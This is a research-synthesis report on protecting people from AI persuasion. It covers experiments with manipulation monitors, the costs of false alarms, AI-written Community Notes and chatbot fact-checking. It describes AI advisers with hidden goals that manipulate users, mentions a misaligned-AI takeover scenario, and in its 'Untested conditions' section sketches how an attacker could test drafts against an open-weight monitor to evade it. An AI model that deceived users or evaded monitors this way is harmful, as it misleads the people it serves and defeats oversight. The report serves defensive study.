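The assistant's instructions tell it to step in only for clear signs of manipulation, such as false urgency, guilt, impersonation of an authority, or pressure that grows after the user has resisted. It should stay silent if the request looks routine, the user is coping well, or it is only speculating. Each note rates the risk as medium or high, explains the problem in two or three sentences, and suggests one concrete action.

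In the naval-base case, the monitor would stay silent while the fake dock worker chatted about diesel prices. If he then wrote that postal votes were due that night, the monitor might tell the voter that the deadline is false and suggest she look it up on the election office's website.

The other two systems give users different kinds of information. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) describes DISARM, an interface that puts a small tag under each manipulative reply. Users who open the tag see the suspect phrase highlighted, the name of the tactic, an explanation of how it may be affecting them, and the hidden aim it may serve. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) describes an animated dog beside the chat that barks when a separate AI model detects one of five manipulative patterns, such as flattery or favouring a brand.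 The dog names the suspected pattern and asks the user a question about the message, but doesn't recommend a decision.

### Effects on decisions and beliefs

Wachowiak and colleagues had 120 people make four decisions, each after a conversation with an AI adviser. For every participant, two of the advisers had a hidden goal and two gave honest help. Some participants had a monitor throughout and the others had none. Without a monitor, advisers with a hidden goal got the decision they wanted 65.4 per cent of the time. With one, they succeeded 30.4 per cent of the time. The size of the reduction depended on the decision:

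| Decision | Adviser's hidden goal | Reduction in success with a monitor (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Which of three funds to invest in | A worse fund that pays the broker a high fee | 45 |
| Which files a coding assistant may use | Access to the user's entire home folder | 39 |
| Which business plan to present to a board | The bolder plan, despite data suggesting a worse payoff | 38 |
| Which of two candidates to hire | The weaker candidate | 19 |

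The reduction for hiring was small enough that it could be due to chance. Each row compares only about 30 conversations with a monitor to about 30 without one, so the differences between decisions are imprecise. But hiring may also be harder to monitor. Both candidates have strengths, and an adviser who keeps bringing up one candidate's weaknesses could be steering the user or doing the job properly. Arguments about a naval base are probably closer to the hiring case than to a request for access to someone's whole home folder, which is obviously suspicious.

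The 65.4 per cent includes people who would have chosen badly without any pressure, so it doesn't measure the effect of persuasion alone. Smith and colleagues came closer to measuring that effect by asking people, before and after a conversation, how true they thought a statement was. In their study, 488 Americans sought advice from an AI model that was secretly steering them towards a harmful belief, for instance by encouraging high-risk decisions when someone asked about managing money. On a 100-point scale, people without DISARM moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief, and people with it moved 3.3 points, or 78 per cent less.

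This result shows what accurate warnings could achieve, but not that a monitor can produce them. DISARM's warnings came from the persuading model's own records rather than from detection. The model had to record its tactic and hidden aim before writing each reply, and the interface displayed that record. The team had first tried using an AI classifier to identify the tactics from the text. On a sample of 100 replies, two of the researchers agreed with each other only moderately, and the classifier's agreement with them was close to chance. A monitor on a voter's phone would have no access to a foreign account's plans, so it would need a classifier that can reliably identify tactics from the text.

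After the third reply, everyone in the DISARM group also saw a compulsory notice that the chatbot could be manipulative, followed by a short tutorial. Smith and colleagues tested all of this together, so they can't tell how much of the protection came from the notice and how much from the explanations.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues did use a working detector. Their 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that followed a script to manipulate them at ten points. For example, it described one real hotel as a "boutique gem" and gave another a single plain sentence, although the first had worse ratings and cost more. The researchers compared four defences with no defence at all:

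| Group (30 people each) | Share of steered choices that went the chatbot's way |
|---|---|
| No defence | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand on the five patterns | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of a manipulative message | 59.3% |
| Immediate warning that users could dismiss | 53.7% |
| Immediate warning that users had to answer in writing | 63.0% |

Only the dismissable warning made a statistically clear difference. Half of the people with no defence chose the worse hotel, compared with 13 per cent of those who got that warning. The other three groups also followed the chatbot less often than the undefended group, but each group had only 30 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

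### Monitors weaker than the persuader

A monitor can offer some protection even when its model is less capable than the persuader's. In the experiment with human participants, the monitor was Gemini 2.5 Flash and the persuader was the newer and more capable Gemini 3 Flash.

Wachowiak and colleagues examined this more systematically in simulations where AI models also played the users. The simulations covered 14 situations, including a vote and an attempt to get classified files, and used models from seven families. In each family, the strongest model tried to persuade the weakest. It succeeded 34.7 per cent of the time without a monitor and 12.3 per cent of the time across all the monitors. The success rate was 13.5 per cent with a monitor no more capable than the user it protected, 12.8 per cent with a mid-sized one, and 10.8 per cent with one as capable as the persuader. The weakest monitors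 therefore reduced the success rate by almost nine-tenths as much as the strongest did.

One likely reason is that the monitor has an easier task than the persuader. It can often protect the user by pointing out, for example, that the adviser has dodged a question three times, which doesn't require winning the argument or knowing the right answer.

The team also tested small monitors against three strong persuaders: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemma 3 4B best balanced stopping manipulation with leaving honest advice alone. Gemma 3 4B is an open-weight model that can run on an ordinary laptop, so its users wouldn't need to send their private conversations to another company.

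The simulations are better for comparing monitors than for predicting how well a monitor would protect people, because the simulated users followed the monitor's advice much more closely than people did. The simulations, which the team ran between March and May 2026, also don't cover persuaders far more capable than any model available then.

### Explanations, timing and effort

The monitor's explanations seem to matter. In a further simulation, some monitors could write full notes and others could only send a fixed alert that the conversation was risky. Persuaders succeeded 23 percentage points less often against users who got full notes. Instructing the simulated users to be sceptical worked fairly well, although several monitors did better. Wachowiak and colleagues haven't yet compared full notes with fixed alerts in human participants, so some of the protection in their experiment may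 have come from just having a monitor.

Warnings given before a conversation can also help, although the results for briefings in the AI Watchdog experiment were unclear. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) tested a short notice in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The notice explained that people can instruct AI models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. Participants then talked with a model that tried to change their views on housing policy or one of 15 other political questions.

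The notice reduced the change in people's views by about 48 per cent. This was a modest reduction of 1.8 points in the first experiment and about 3 in the second, where the estimate was less certain. Also telling people which way the model would argue had no clear added benefit. If such a notice works outside experiments, a messaging app could show it to everyone at almost no cost, so a monitor should have to work better than the notice to justify reading people's messages. Nobody has compared the two directly.

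Forcing people to stop and think did not clearly help in the AI Watchdog experiment. People who had to answer each warning in writing did no better than those who could dismiss it, and their results were not clearly different from those of people with no defence. Poonsiriwong and colleagues suggest that writing an answer may use up attention that people need to examine the chatbot's message, but they didn't measure attention.

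### Noticing manipulation and resisting it

People who got AI Watchdog's dismissable warning followed the chatbot's steering much less often than the undefended group, but they were no better at spotting manipulation. Participants could click a flag beside any message they thought was manipulative, and 80 per cent of them never flagged a manipulative message. The group that got the warning flagged 4.3 per cent of the manipulative messages, about the same as the 3.7 per cent in the undefended group. They were also no more likely to say afterwards that the chatbot had manipulated them.

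Participants may have noticed more than the low flagging rate suggests, since people who have just seen a dog bark at a message may see no point in flagging it themselves. But other results also suggest that people can notice a pattern without resisting it. The pattern participants flagged most often was the chatbot's claim to human memories or feelings, such as remembering the smell of bread, yet they still went along with it 73 per cent of the time.

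People using DISARM also resisted the chatbot without confronting it much. They didn't push back at all in 40.5 per cent of their messages, and they challenged the chatbot's motives in under 5 per cent, for instance by asking whether it was manipulating them. They more often disputed its arguments or asked for alternatives. Those who pushed back less tended to move further towards the harmful belief, but this doesn't show that pushing back protects people, because those who are hard to persuade may also argue more.

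Other experiments found the reverse. People became warier of an AI system, but it still influenced them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), 2,610 people used a chatbot that always took their side to discuss a real personal conflict. Some saw a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner slightly lowered their trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective, but it did not clearly change how right they thought they had been or how willing they were to make amends.

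Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, a feeling the banner did not reduce. If so, warnings may be less effective against an account that poses as a friend, like the fake dock worker's, than against one that argues a case.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, found a similar gap in shopping. Participants chose an e-book with the help of an AI model that secretly promoted a random fifth of the catalogue. They picked a promoted book 61.2 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent expected by chance. When the researchers told people about the promotion beforehand and labelled the books as sponsored, people picked one 55.5 per cent of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. Their accuracy at identifying the promoted books roughly doubled, from 18 to 35 per cent.

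These shoppers weren't necessarily making a mistake, since a sponsored book can still be good, but in the AI Watchdog experiment the favoured hotel was worse on price and ratings. A warning may have more effect if it gives people a reason to choose differently as well as a reason to distrust the adviser. Researchers need to measure what users decide, because asking them whether they noticed anything can make a monitor look better or worse than it is.

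### The cost of false alarms

A monitor can also lead people to make worse decisions when their adviser is honest. In the experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues, participants with honest advisers made the right decision 8.6 percentage points less often with a monitor than without one.

Most of the harm came in the hiring and investment tasks. In the hiring task, the monitor often mistook ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for an attempt to steer the user. In one case it warned that an honest adviser who raised doubts about the user's favourite candidate was "aiming to unseat your decision". In the investment task, it treated honest advice to choose the fund with the best average return as potentially manipulative, and encouraged some users' existing worry about the worst outcome.

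In the file-access task, the false alarms did less harm. Users who refused an honest request for a folder usually offered a sensible alternative, such as uploading only the files the assistant needed. In the board-pitch task, the monitor even helped users with an honest adviser make good decisions more often.

Whether a monitor does more good than harm depends on how often its user meets manipulation. Let *m* be the share of conversations that are manipulative. In every 100 manipulative conversations, the monitor prevents about 35.0 bad decisions (65.4 − 30.4). In every 100 honest ones, it causes about 8.6. It therefore prevents more bad decisions than it causes if:

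35.0 × *m* > 8.6 × (1 − *m*)

*m* > 8.6 / (35.0 + 8.6) ≈ 0.20

The monitor prevents more bad decisions than it causes only if more than about one conversation in five is manipulative. If 300 out of 1,000 conversations are manipulative, it prevents 105 bad decisions and causes 60. If only 50 are, it prevents about 18 and causes about 82.

Half of the conversations in the experiment were manipulative, which is well above this threshold. The share in most people's conversations is probably far below it. If 5 per cent of conversations were manipulative, the loss from false alarms would have to fall from 8.6 points to about 1.8 for a monitor to break even.

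The threshold is a rough guide, because each group had only about 120 conversations with honest advisers. It would be 8 per cent if the true loss from false alarms were 3 points, and 30 per cent if the loss were 15 points. In the simulations, honest advisers lost 14.8 points and manipulative ones lost 22.4, which puts the threshold at about 40 per cent.

The calculation also treats all bad decisions as equally bad. Suppose a bad decision caused by manipulation does *k* times as much harm as one caused by a false alarm. The threshold then becomes:

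*m* > 8.6 / (35.0 × *k* + 8.6)

If *k* is 10, the monitor is worth having when more than about 2.4 per cent of conversations are manipulative. A *k* of 10 could be realistic for file access, where giving a thief the whole home folder is much worse than making an honest assistant ask for files one at a time. The calculation is harder to apply to a referendum, because there is no agreed right answer against which to count bad decisions.

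A user can also raise *m* by choosing which conversations the monitor reads. Suppose the voter in the naval-base case has 40 conversations in a week, two of them with fake accounts. If the monitor reads all 40, 5 per cent are manipulative. If it reads only the six with strangers, a third are manipulative, and the monitor is worth using even if both kinds of bad decision matter equally. But a monitor that reads only conversations with strangers would miss an account that impersonates someone she already knows, like the clone of the Iranian activist's account.

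Monitors could also show users only high-risk warnings. In the simulations, monitors issued more than twice as many high-risk warnings about manipulative advisers as about honest ones, but fewer medium-risk warnings. Hiding the medium-risk warnings might therefore remove many false alarms, but nobody has tested how much protection users would lose.

The other two experiments can't complete this calculation. Smith and colleagues didn't include an honest adviser, so their results don't show how DISARM would affect good advice. AI Watchdog raised many false alarms. Participants who got dismissable warnings received about four for the 18 messages they saw that were not meant to be manipulative. The detector agreed with the script 92 per cent of the time when the researchers were selecting a detector, but only about 80 per cent of the time during the experiment. Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared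 the groups only on the choices that the chatbot was steering, so their results don't show whether false alarms spoiled any good choices.

Some evidence suggests that warnings don't make people reject everything an AI says. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had an AI model argue against conspiracy theories that participants believed, and told some of them beforehand that it would try to change their minds. The model was about as effective with those participants as with the others. Its arguments lost much of their effect only when the researchers told it not to use facts or reasoning. Orchinik and Rand found that their notice didn't significantly reduce people's general trust in AI.

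These results suggest that people who know an AI is trying to persuade them can still respond to good evidence. But the two teams used different warnings, models and topics, and neither tested a monitor that comments on individual messages. Telling a user that a specific argument is a trick is more likely to make her reject a sound argument than a general warning that the AI is trying to persuade her.

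### Untested conditions

The persuaders in these experiments had no instructions for getting past a monitor. A real attacker could download an open-weight monitor, run it on a dozen drafts of each message and send the most persuasive one that triggers no warning. The reward model described earlier chose among drafts in much the same way.

Attackers might lose some influence by evading detection. When Salvi and colleagues told their shopping model to hide its intent, accuracy at identifying the promoted books fell below 10 per cent. People also chose the promoted books less often, only 40.7 per cent of the time, so the effect above chance fell by half, from about 41 percentage points to 21. A monitor might therefore offer some protection even when it never sends a warning, because it forces persuaders to be more subtle. However, this model was only instructed to be subtle, and a model trained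 against a particular monitor might learn to avoid detection without losing as much influence.

Each experiment also took place in a single session. Smith and colleagues note that people can get used to repeated warnings and start to ignore them. A voter who had one session like those in the AI Watchdog experiment every day for six weeks would see about 170 false alarms before the referendum.

She might also struggle to learn from experience whether to trust the monitor. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which people talked repeatedly with an AI adviser. They learned how far to trust it only if researchers told them the right answers. Without that feedback, an adviser that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right. If the same is true of monitors, people could go on following a bad one for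 months. Participants in the experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues gave their monitor an average trust rating of 3.9 out of 5, despite its false alarms.

None of the three monitors was tested on people with strong political loyalties. Most of the decisions involved things like hotels, funds and job candidates, and Smith and colleagues deliberately gave people topics on which they had no firm view. A voter who already dislikes the naval base might conclude from a warning about an anti-base message that the monitor supports the government. Orchinik and Rand did study political questions, but their notice appeared before the conversation and didn't criticise any particular argument.

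The researchers decided who would have a monitor, but outside an experiment people have to install one and leave it on. In the AI Watchdog experiment, participants who trusted AI more were somewhat more likely to follow the chatbot's steering and less likely to think it had manipulated them. These findings suggest that the people who would benefit most from a monitor may see the least reason to install one, although the link between trust and following the chatbot was weak, and the researchers measured trust only after the conversations.

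## Can filters and fact-checkers protect a whole population?

A monitoring assistant protects only the people who install it, whereas a warning on a public post can help everyone who reads the post. Platforms can filter a message out of feeds, attach a label or note to it, or offer a chatbot that checks it on request. Most of the field evidence comes from X (formerly Twitter), which publishes its fact-checking data, so the evidence covers public posts much better than private messages.

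### Keeping messages out of feeds

Social media companies mostly rank posts by how likely users are to engage with them. *Design Sketches* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes feeds that would instead rank new posts using surveys that ask people, days later, which posts had been worth their time. Forethought thinks a basic version is already possible, but expects resistance from platforms that depend on advertising revenue. The idea has no field results. It also may not protect people against persuasion, because someone who still believes a false story may well say it was worth reading.

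Platforms can also look for fake accounts, usually by searching for accounts whose activity is too similar to be independent, such as dozens that post the same text within minutes. Nobody has to decide what is true, so this method could catch the fake dock workers in the naval-base case even if they posted only accurate statements. But Schroeder and colleagues expect AI swarms to vary their slang, photographs and posting times, and to learn to imitate real grassroots movements. They propose constant monitoring with public audits, mainly to make attacks more expensive. They report no field test of a detector against such a swarm.

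Detectors have the same problem with false alarms as monitoring assistants, because fake accounts are rare. Suppose 5,000 of a country's 5 million accounts are fake, and a detector catches 90 per cent of the fakes while wrongly flagging one real account in a thousand. It flags 4,500 fake accounts and about 5,000 real ones. If the platform removes every flagged account, more than half of those it removes will belong to real people.

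Proof of origin instead lets honest users show that they are real. A platform could require a cryptographic credential that shows an account belongs to a person without revealing the person's name. Schroeder and colleagues consider this one of the most promising ways to make mass manipulation harder, but they point out that millions of people online have no identity documents and that attackers can hijack verified accounts. Requiring real names would also endanger dissidents and whistleblowers.

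### Labels

Labels leave a post up and give readers information about it. Labelling text as AI-written has only a small effect. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that this label lowered people's ratings of a headline's accuracy by 2.66 percentage points, whether the headline was true or false. Labelling false headlines as false lowered the ratings by 9.33 points. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) also found, in an experiment with articles about universal basic income, that AI labels had little effect beyond lowering perceived accuracy. If the government in the naval-base case labels its chatbots and the foreign accounts don't label theirs, the label will mainly reduce the government's credibility.

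Schroeder and colleagues propose a more specific label as part of an optional "AI shield". The shield, which is still only a proposal, would estimate how likely a post is to come from a swarm, mark suspicious posts with a short explanation, and let the user hide them or move them down the feed. It could score posts on the user's device to protect privacy, and users could pool anonymous reports to warn others early. But a swarm could also submit reports, vouching for its own propaganda and getting genuine opponents flagged.

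### Context notes written by AI

In X's Community Notes programme, volunteers write short notes explaining what is wrong with posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. An algorithm estimates each rater's viewpoint from past ratings, and X displays a note only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. If only opponents of the naval base approved of a note about its accident record, X wouldn't display it, no matter how many approved.

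Since September 2025, approved AI accounts have also been able to write notes, but people still do the rating. AI accounts wrote about 11 per cent of helpful notes in December 2025, according to Indicator, a publication that covers online deception. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 per cent of all visible notes.

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), by X's own team, describes the largest of these systems. The system drafts notes with versions of Grok, X's built-in AI model, and discards drafts that raters would probably dislike. In June 2026 it wrote 52 per cent of the notes that X displayed. The number of displayed notes per day rose by 86 per cent in the year after AI writers arrived. On 42 per cent of posts with a displayed note, no human had proposed one. Some of those posts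 would otherwise have gone without a note, but volunteers may also have stopped writing notes because they expected an AI to do it.

Raters seem to like the AI notes. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis of seven months of data by the R Street Institute, a think tank, found that X displayed 18.0 per cent of AI notes and 8.9 per cent of human ones. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because human volunteers also write many notes on things like cryptocurrency spam, which AI accounts mostly ignore.

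Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, made a fairer comparison. They built an AI writer that published 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026, and compared these with human notes on the same posts. On a scale from 0 to 1, politically neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. X nevertheless displayed only 13.1 per cent of the AI notes, compared with 18.0 per cent of the human ones. One reason is that X lets AI accounts see a post only after enough users have flagged it, so their notes tend to arrive later and collect fewer ratings.

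The most common complaint about AI notes was that they were unnecessary. Li and Bakker found that their system sometimes corrected jokes or opinions as if they were factual claims. It also had no clear advantage on posts about AI-generated content, a weakness that will matter more as fake images improve.

These ratings measure approval, not accuracy. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes about COVID-19 vaccines that found 97 per cent of them entirely accurate, but the study predates the AI writers.

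### Speed and coverage

Community Notes often arrive after most people have seen the post. According to *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026), posts in spring 2025 took a median of 21 hours to get their first helpful note. AI can write a note in minutes, but it has to wait for people both before and after writing it. Miller and colleagues report that posts were typically about three hours old when they reached even the largest of the feeds that X supplies to AI writers. R Street Institute found that notes that received a verdict then waited a median of about six hours for it, whether a person or an AI had written them.

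Most notes never get a verdict. R Street Institute found that 71.5 per cent of AI notes had too few ratings or too little agreement across political lines to get one. Adding more AI writers can't fix this, because X is now short of human raters. AI could rate the notes too, but then X would lose the human agreement that gives them their authority.

The best estimate of coverage comes from *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), which examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify in January and February 2026. Only 15.6 per cent of these posts had received a note, and only 3.3 per cent had one on display. Posts with a displayed note were more popular than average but accounted for only 5.3 per cent of the likes. Many of the posts without one didn't need a correction, though. Of the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51.4 per cent true.

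Another gap is that X doesn't display notes that confirm a post, even though people can be misled into doubting something true. Volunteers wrote 2,981 such notes about the posts in this sample, and ordinary users never saw them. In the naval-base case, the foreign accounts might spread doubts about an accurate water test, and a system that can only flag falsehoods could do little to restore confidence in the test.

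### Checking on request

Chatbots can both confirm true posts and correct false ones. Anyone on X can reply to a post and ask Grok whether it is true. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted 1.67 million English-language requests to Grok and a rival chatbot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025.

Grok usually answers within three minutes, but Bobek and colleagues found that people who wanted a post verified typically asked about six hours after it appeared. A typical reply from Grok had only 44 views, while a note on a popular post can reach millions of people. About 77 per cent of users in the sample asked Grok only once, although the sample will have missed some repeat requests.

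Accuracy is hard to judge because experts disagree too. Wack and Warren report that in a test on 188 posts, Grok agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9 per cent of the time, while the professionals agreed with one another 59.3 per cent of the time. Grok was about as reliable as a second professional by this measure, but a user would often get a different verdict by asking someone else. When both chatbots rated the same post, one called it true and the other false in 13.6 per cent of cases.

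In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that chatbots' fact-checking verdicts improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. But when participants knew that a verdict came from Grok, Democrats and Republicans responded differently. Republicans are also more likely to ask Grok, while Democrats are more likely to ask Perplexity. Voters with equally capable checkers may therefore still receive, or accept, different answers.

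Taiwan has tools that do the same for private messages. Users of LINE, the country's most popular messaging app, can forward a suspicious message to Cofacts, a chatbot that looks for a matching entry in a database of checks by volunteers. This works well for a rumour that thousands of people forward, because one check can serve them all, but less well against an AI that writes a new message for each voter. The user also has to be suspicious, and someone who trusts the fake dock worker has no reason to forward his messages. The pilot app that Buterin mentioned avoids this problem by scanning messages on the phone.

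### When the fact-checker is wrong or unsure

An inaccurate fact-check can be worse than none. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants also saw a verdict from ChatGPT 3.5 under each headline. The model correctly identified 90 per cent of the false headlines, but called 20 per cent of the true ones false and was unsure about another 65 per cent.

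Overall, the AI's verdicts made people no better at telling true headlines from false ones, while human fact-checks improved this ability by 18 points. When the AI wrongly called a true headline false, belief in it fell by about 13 points. When the AI was unsure about a false headline, belief in it rose by 9 points, perhaps because readers took "unsure" to mean the story might be true.

Current models with web search make far fewer of these errors, so the overall result is out of date. The findings on how people react to wrong and uncertain verdicts probably still hold, because they depend on how people read a verdict. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) also found that answers expressing low confidence made people more likely to move away from the AI's position. When the evidence is incomplete, a checker that says it is uncertain may therefore lead readers to the wrong conclusion,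 but one that hides its uncertainty will sometimes mislead them outright.

Evidence is usually incomplete during a crisis, when an attacker has most to gain. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes this problem in a conflict that produced a flood of fake footage and recycled images. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* cites a case in which Grok wrongly blamed a transgender pilot for a helicopter crash. It also reports that Grok and Perplexity rated as true 21 to 28 per cent of the posts that Community Notes had found misleading.

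People who rely on AI checks may also get worse at judging claims themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 67 people who judged news items over a month, sometimes after discussing them with a chatbot. Their accuracy rose by 21 per cent with the chatbot's help, but by the fourth week it had fallen by 15.3 per cent on new items judged without help. The study was small and each session included only a few items, so the size of the decline is uncertain. If the decline is real, a population that relied on good tools would be more vulnerable whenever those tools failed or an attacker used a channel they didn't cover.

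### Proposals for broader tools

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) propose several shared tools that would extend this protection beyond X, and the 2026 sketches add personal ones. None of them exists yet in its full form:

| Tool | What it would do | What exists, and the main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Community notes for everything | Show context on misleading content anywhere on the web | AI notes on X; other sites and browsers would have to adopt them |
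| Rhetoric highlighting | Underline unsupported claims, loaded language and misused citations | Early versions of the assessment software; cost |
| Reliability tracking | Show how often a public figure's past claims and predictions held up | Early prototypes; winning trust and avoiding lawsuits |
| Provenance tracing | Trace a claim back through its citations to the original data | No complete system; complexity, and little value until it is large |
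| Guardian angel | Warn a user who is about to do something she may regret | No complete system; it must be reliable enough not to annoy people |

The costs depend heavily on how many people can share a check. Forethought estimates that an AI note on a post would cost between 1 and 10 cents. If 10,000 people read the post, even a 10-cent note costs only a thousandth of a cent per reader. Rhetoric highlighting could cost much more. Someone who reads 30 pages an hour, at 20 sentences a page, reads 600 sentences. If the software makes five calls to an AI model per sentence and each uses 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), an hour of reading takes 3 million tokens. Forethought estimates that this would cost at least $1, and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars.

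Private persuasion removes this economy of scale. When a foreign account writes a different message to every voter, each check serves one reader, and no crowd sees the message to rate it. The attacker also pays for a separate conversation with each voter, so the defender isn't necessarily worse off. But shared notes, the cheapest and best-tested of these tools, don't help in private chats.

Forethought sees adoption as a bigger obstacle than technology for many of these tools, because they are most valuable when many people use them and most people won't seek them out. It suggests building them into platforms and browsers people already use.

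### How much depends on uptake

As with the assistants in the naval-base case, low uptake limits what any of these tools can do for a population. Suppose a campaign reaches 30 per cent of people and moves them by 8 points on average, and 40 per cent of those people have a tool that halves the effect. The average shift across the population falls from 2.4 points to:

0.30 × (0.60 × 8 + 0.40 × 4) = 1.92 points

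Even this reduction of a fifth depends on easily persuaded people being as likely as anyone else to use the tool.

Suppose instead that half the people reached are easy to persuade and would move by 14 points without the tool, while the other half would move by only 2. The average is still 8 points, and 40 per cent of people still use the tool in each of these cases:

| Who uses the tool | Easily persuaded people | Hard-to-persuade people | Average shift across the population |
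|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups equally | 40% | 40% | 1.92 points |
| Mostly the hard to persuade | 10% | 70% | 2.19 points |
| Mostly the easily persuaded | 70% | 10% | 1.65 points |

If the tool mostly attracts people who are hard to persuade, it prevents only 0.21 points of the shift instead of 0.48, less than half as much, even though it is just as accurate. A survey that found 40 per cent uptake would not show this difference.

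Forethought warns that the people who would gain most from a tool that helps them reflect on their own thinking may be among the least likely to adopt it. In the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, about half of the people who could choose whether to see the AI's verdicts opened nearly all 40, and the rest opened only seven or eight. The researchers didn't measure which group was easier to persuade, so it is unclear whether more persuadable people open more verdicts or fewer.

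### Can protected people shield others?

The calculation leaves out a possible benefit for people without the tool. If users of a fact-checking tool stop sharing false claims, fewer of their friends will see those claims. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which reposts of a misleading post fell by 46 per cent once a note appeared on it.

In the example, suppose the campaign reaches 20 per cent of people directly, and another 10 per cent because those people share its messages. If the 40 per cent with a tool share 46 per cent less, sharing falls by about 18 per cent, and the campaign's total reach falls from 30 to 28.2 per cent. With equal uptake in both groups, the average shift drops from 1.92 to 1.80 points. This helps, but doesn't make up for low uptake. The gain would be larger for a rumour that spreads mainly through sharing, and close to zero for a private conversation with a fake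 dock worker.

The 46 per cent figure may also be too optimistic here. It measures the reduction in reposts after a note appears, when everyone can see the note, including the person thinking about reposting. If half of the reposts have already happened by then, the note reduces the total by 23 per cent. Personal tools might have less effect if the people who install them rarely share doubtful posts anyway. Checks can even increase sharing. In the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, people were almost 10 points more willing to share false headlines when the AI check was inconclusive.

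### The power to filter for everyone

A platform or government could solve the uptake problem by turning the tool on for everybody. In the example, the average shift would fall to 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 points. But whoever ran the tool would influence what the whole population sees, and could misuse that influence or make the same mistake everywhere at once.

Context notes on X already show some of this concentration. Indicator reports that the AI accounts behind half of the visible notes belong to a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers, whose setup choices shape which languages and topics the accounts cover. R Street Institute warns that such operators could introduce a consistent slant. The company that runs X owns the largest system. X's vice-president of product, Keith Coleman, told Indicator that people clearly value the AI notes. Human raters of differing views still decide which notes appear,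 which limits what a biased writer can get past them. But raters can only approve notes that have been written, so a dominant writer could protect a politician by writing none about misleading posts from that politician's side.

Filters that hide posts give their operator more power than notes do, because readers can't object to the removal of posts they never saw. In the naval-base case, a government concealing a fuel leak could classify accurate reports of it as part of the foreign campaign. Some of those reports might come from foreign accounts, which would make the decision easy to defend in public. Schroeder and colleagues are especially wary of states using AI agents to answer manipulation, since a government could turn the agents against dissent. They would accept such agents only with independent oversight, public criteria for what counts as manipulation, and clear labels on everything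 the agents write.

Some designs would give users more control. Schroeder and colleagues want shields to be optional, and Forethought's reliability tracker would let people inspect and adjust how it scores public figures. X's team has published the code of its AI writer, so outsiders can at least check how it works. But the more a tool relies on users to switch it on and adjust it, the more its protection depends on how many people do so. A reasonable compromise would be to hide posts only for users who ask for it but show notes to everyone, since readers can still see the original post and reject the note.

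## What if the attacker's model is stronger, or the assistant is not loyal?

A filter that users control protects them only if the AI behind it can keep up with the persuader and works in their interest. In the experiments described so far, the persuaders were ordinary commercial models of the time, and the researchers built the monitors to help users. A hostile state might have a better model than the public does, and the company that supplies a voter's assistant might have aims of its own.

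### Buterin's argument and the replies

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin argued that people could hold out even against a superintelligent persuader. *AI 2027* is a scenario from April 2025 in which one company's AI becomes far more intelligent than any human. In one ending, the AI is misaligned, meaning that it has goals its developers didn't intend, and it kills almost everyone after winning their trust. Buterin objected that in the scenario the leading AI gains enormous new powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve.

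His argument about persuasion has four premises:

1. People get their information from many separate places, so no single persuader controls what everyone hears.
2. Each person has an AI analyser that is only slightly less capable than the persuader.
3. The analyser runs on the person's own device and is loyal to that person.
4. If there isn't time to protect everyone, it may be enough to protect the people who make the decisions.

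Buterin calls the argument speculative and thinks it gets stronger the longer superhuman AI takes to arrive. Kokotajlo (2025) defended the AI 2027 scenario, which he co-wrote, in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, and other members of the LessWrong forum joined in.

Buterin thinks variety is already increasing as people leave Twitter for smaller networks. That makes persuasion harder for a single actor, but it can also cut people off from anyone who would correct them. Barnes expected that if persuasion became very powerful, people would limit themselves and their children to content that fitted their ideology, for fear of being manipulated by another group's AI.

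Consulting many AI models may also provide less variety than it seems. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out that even thousands of AI companies would train their models with similar methods on similar data. Suppose a voter checks suspicious messages with three assistants from different companies, and each assistant misses one manipulative message in five. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only 0.8 per cent of manipulative messages (0.2³), but that rises to about 10 per cent if half of each assistant's misses come from a flaw that all three share.

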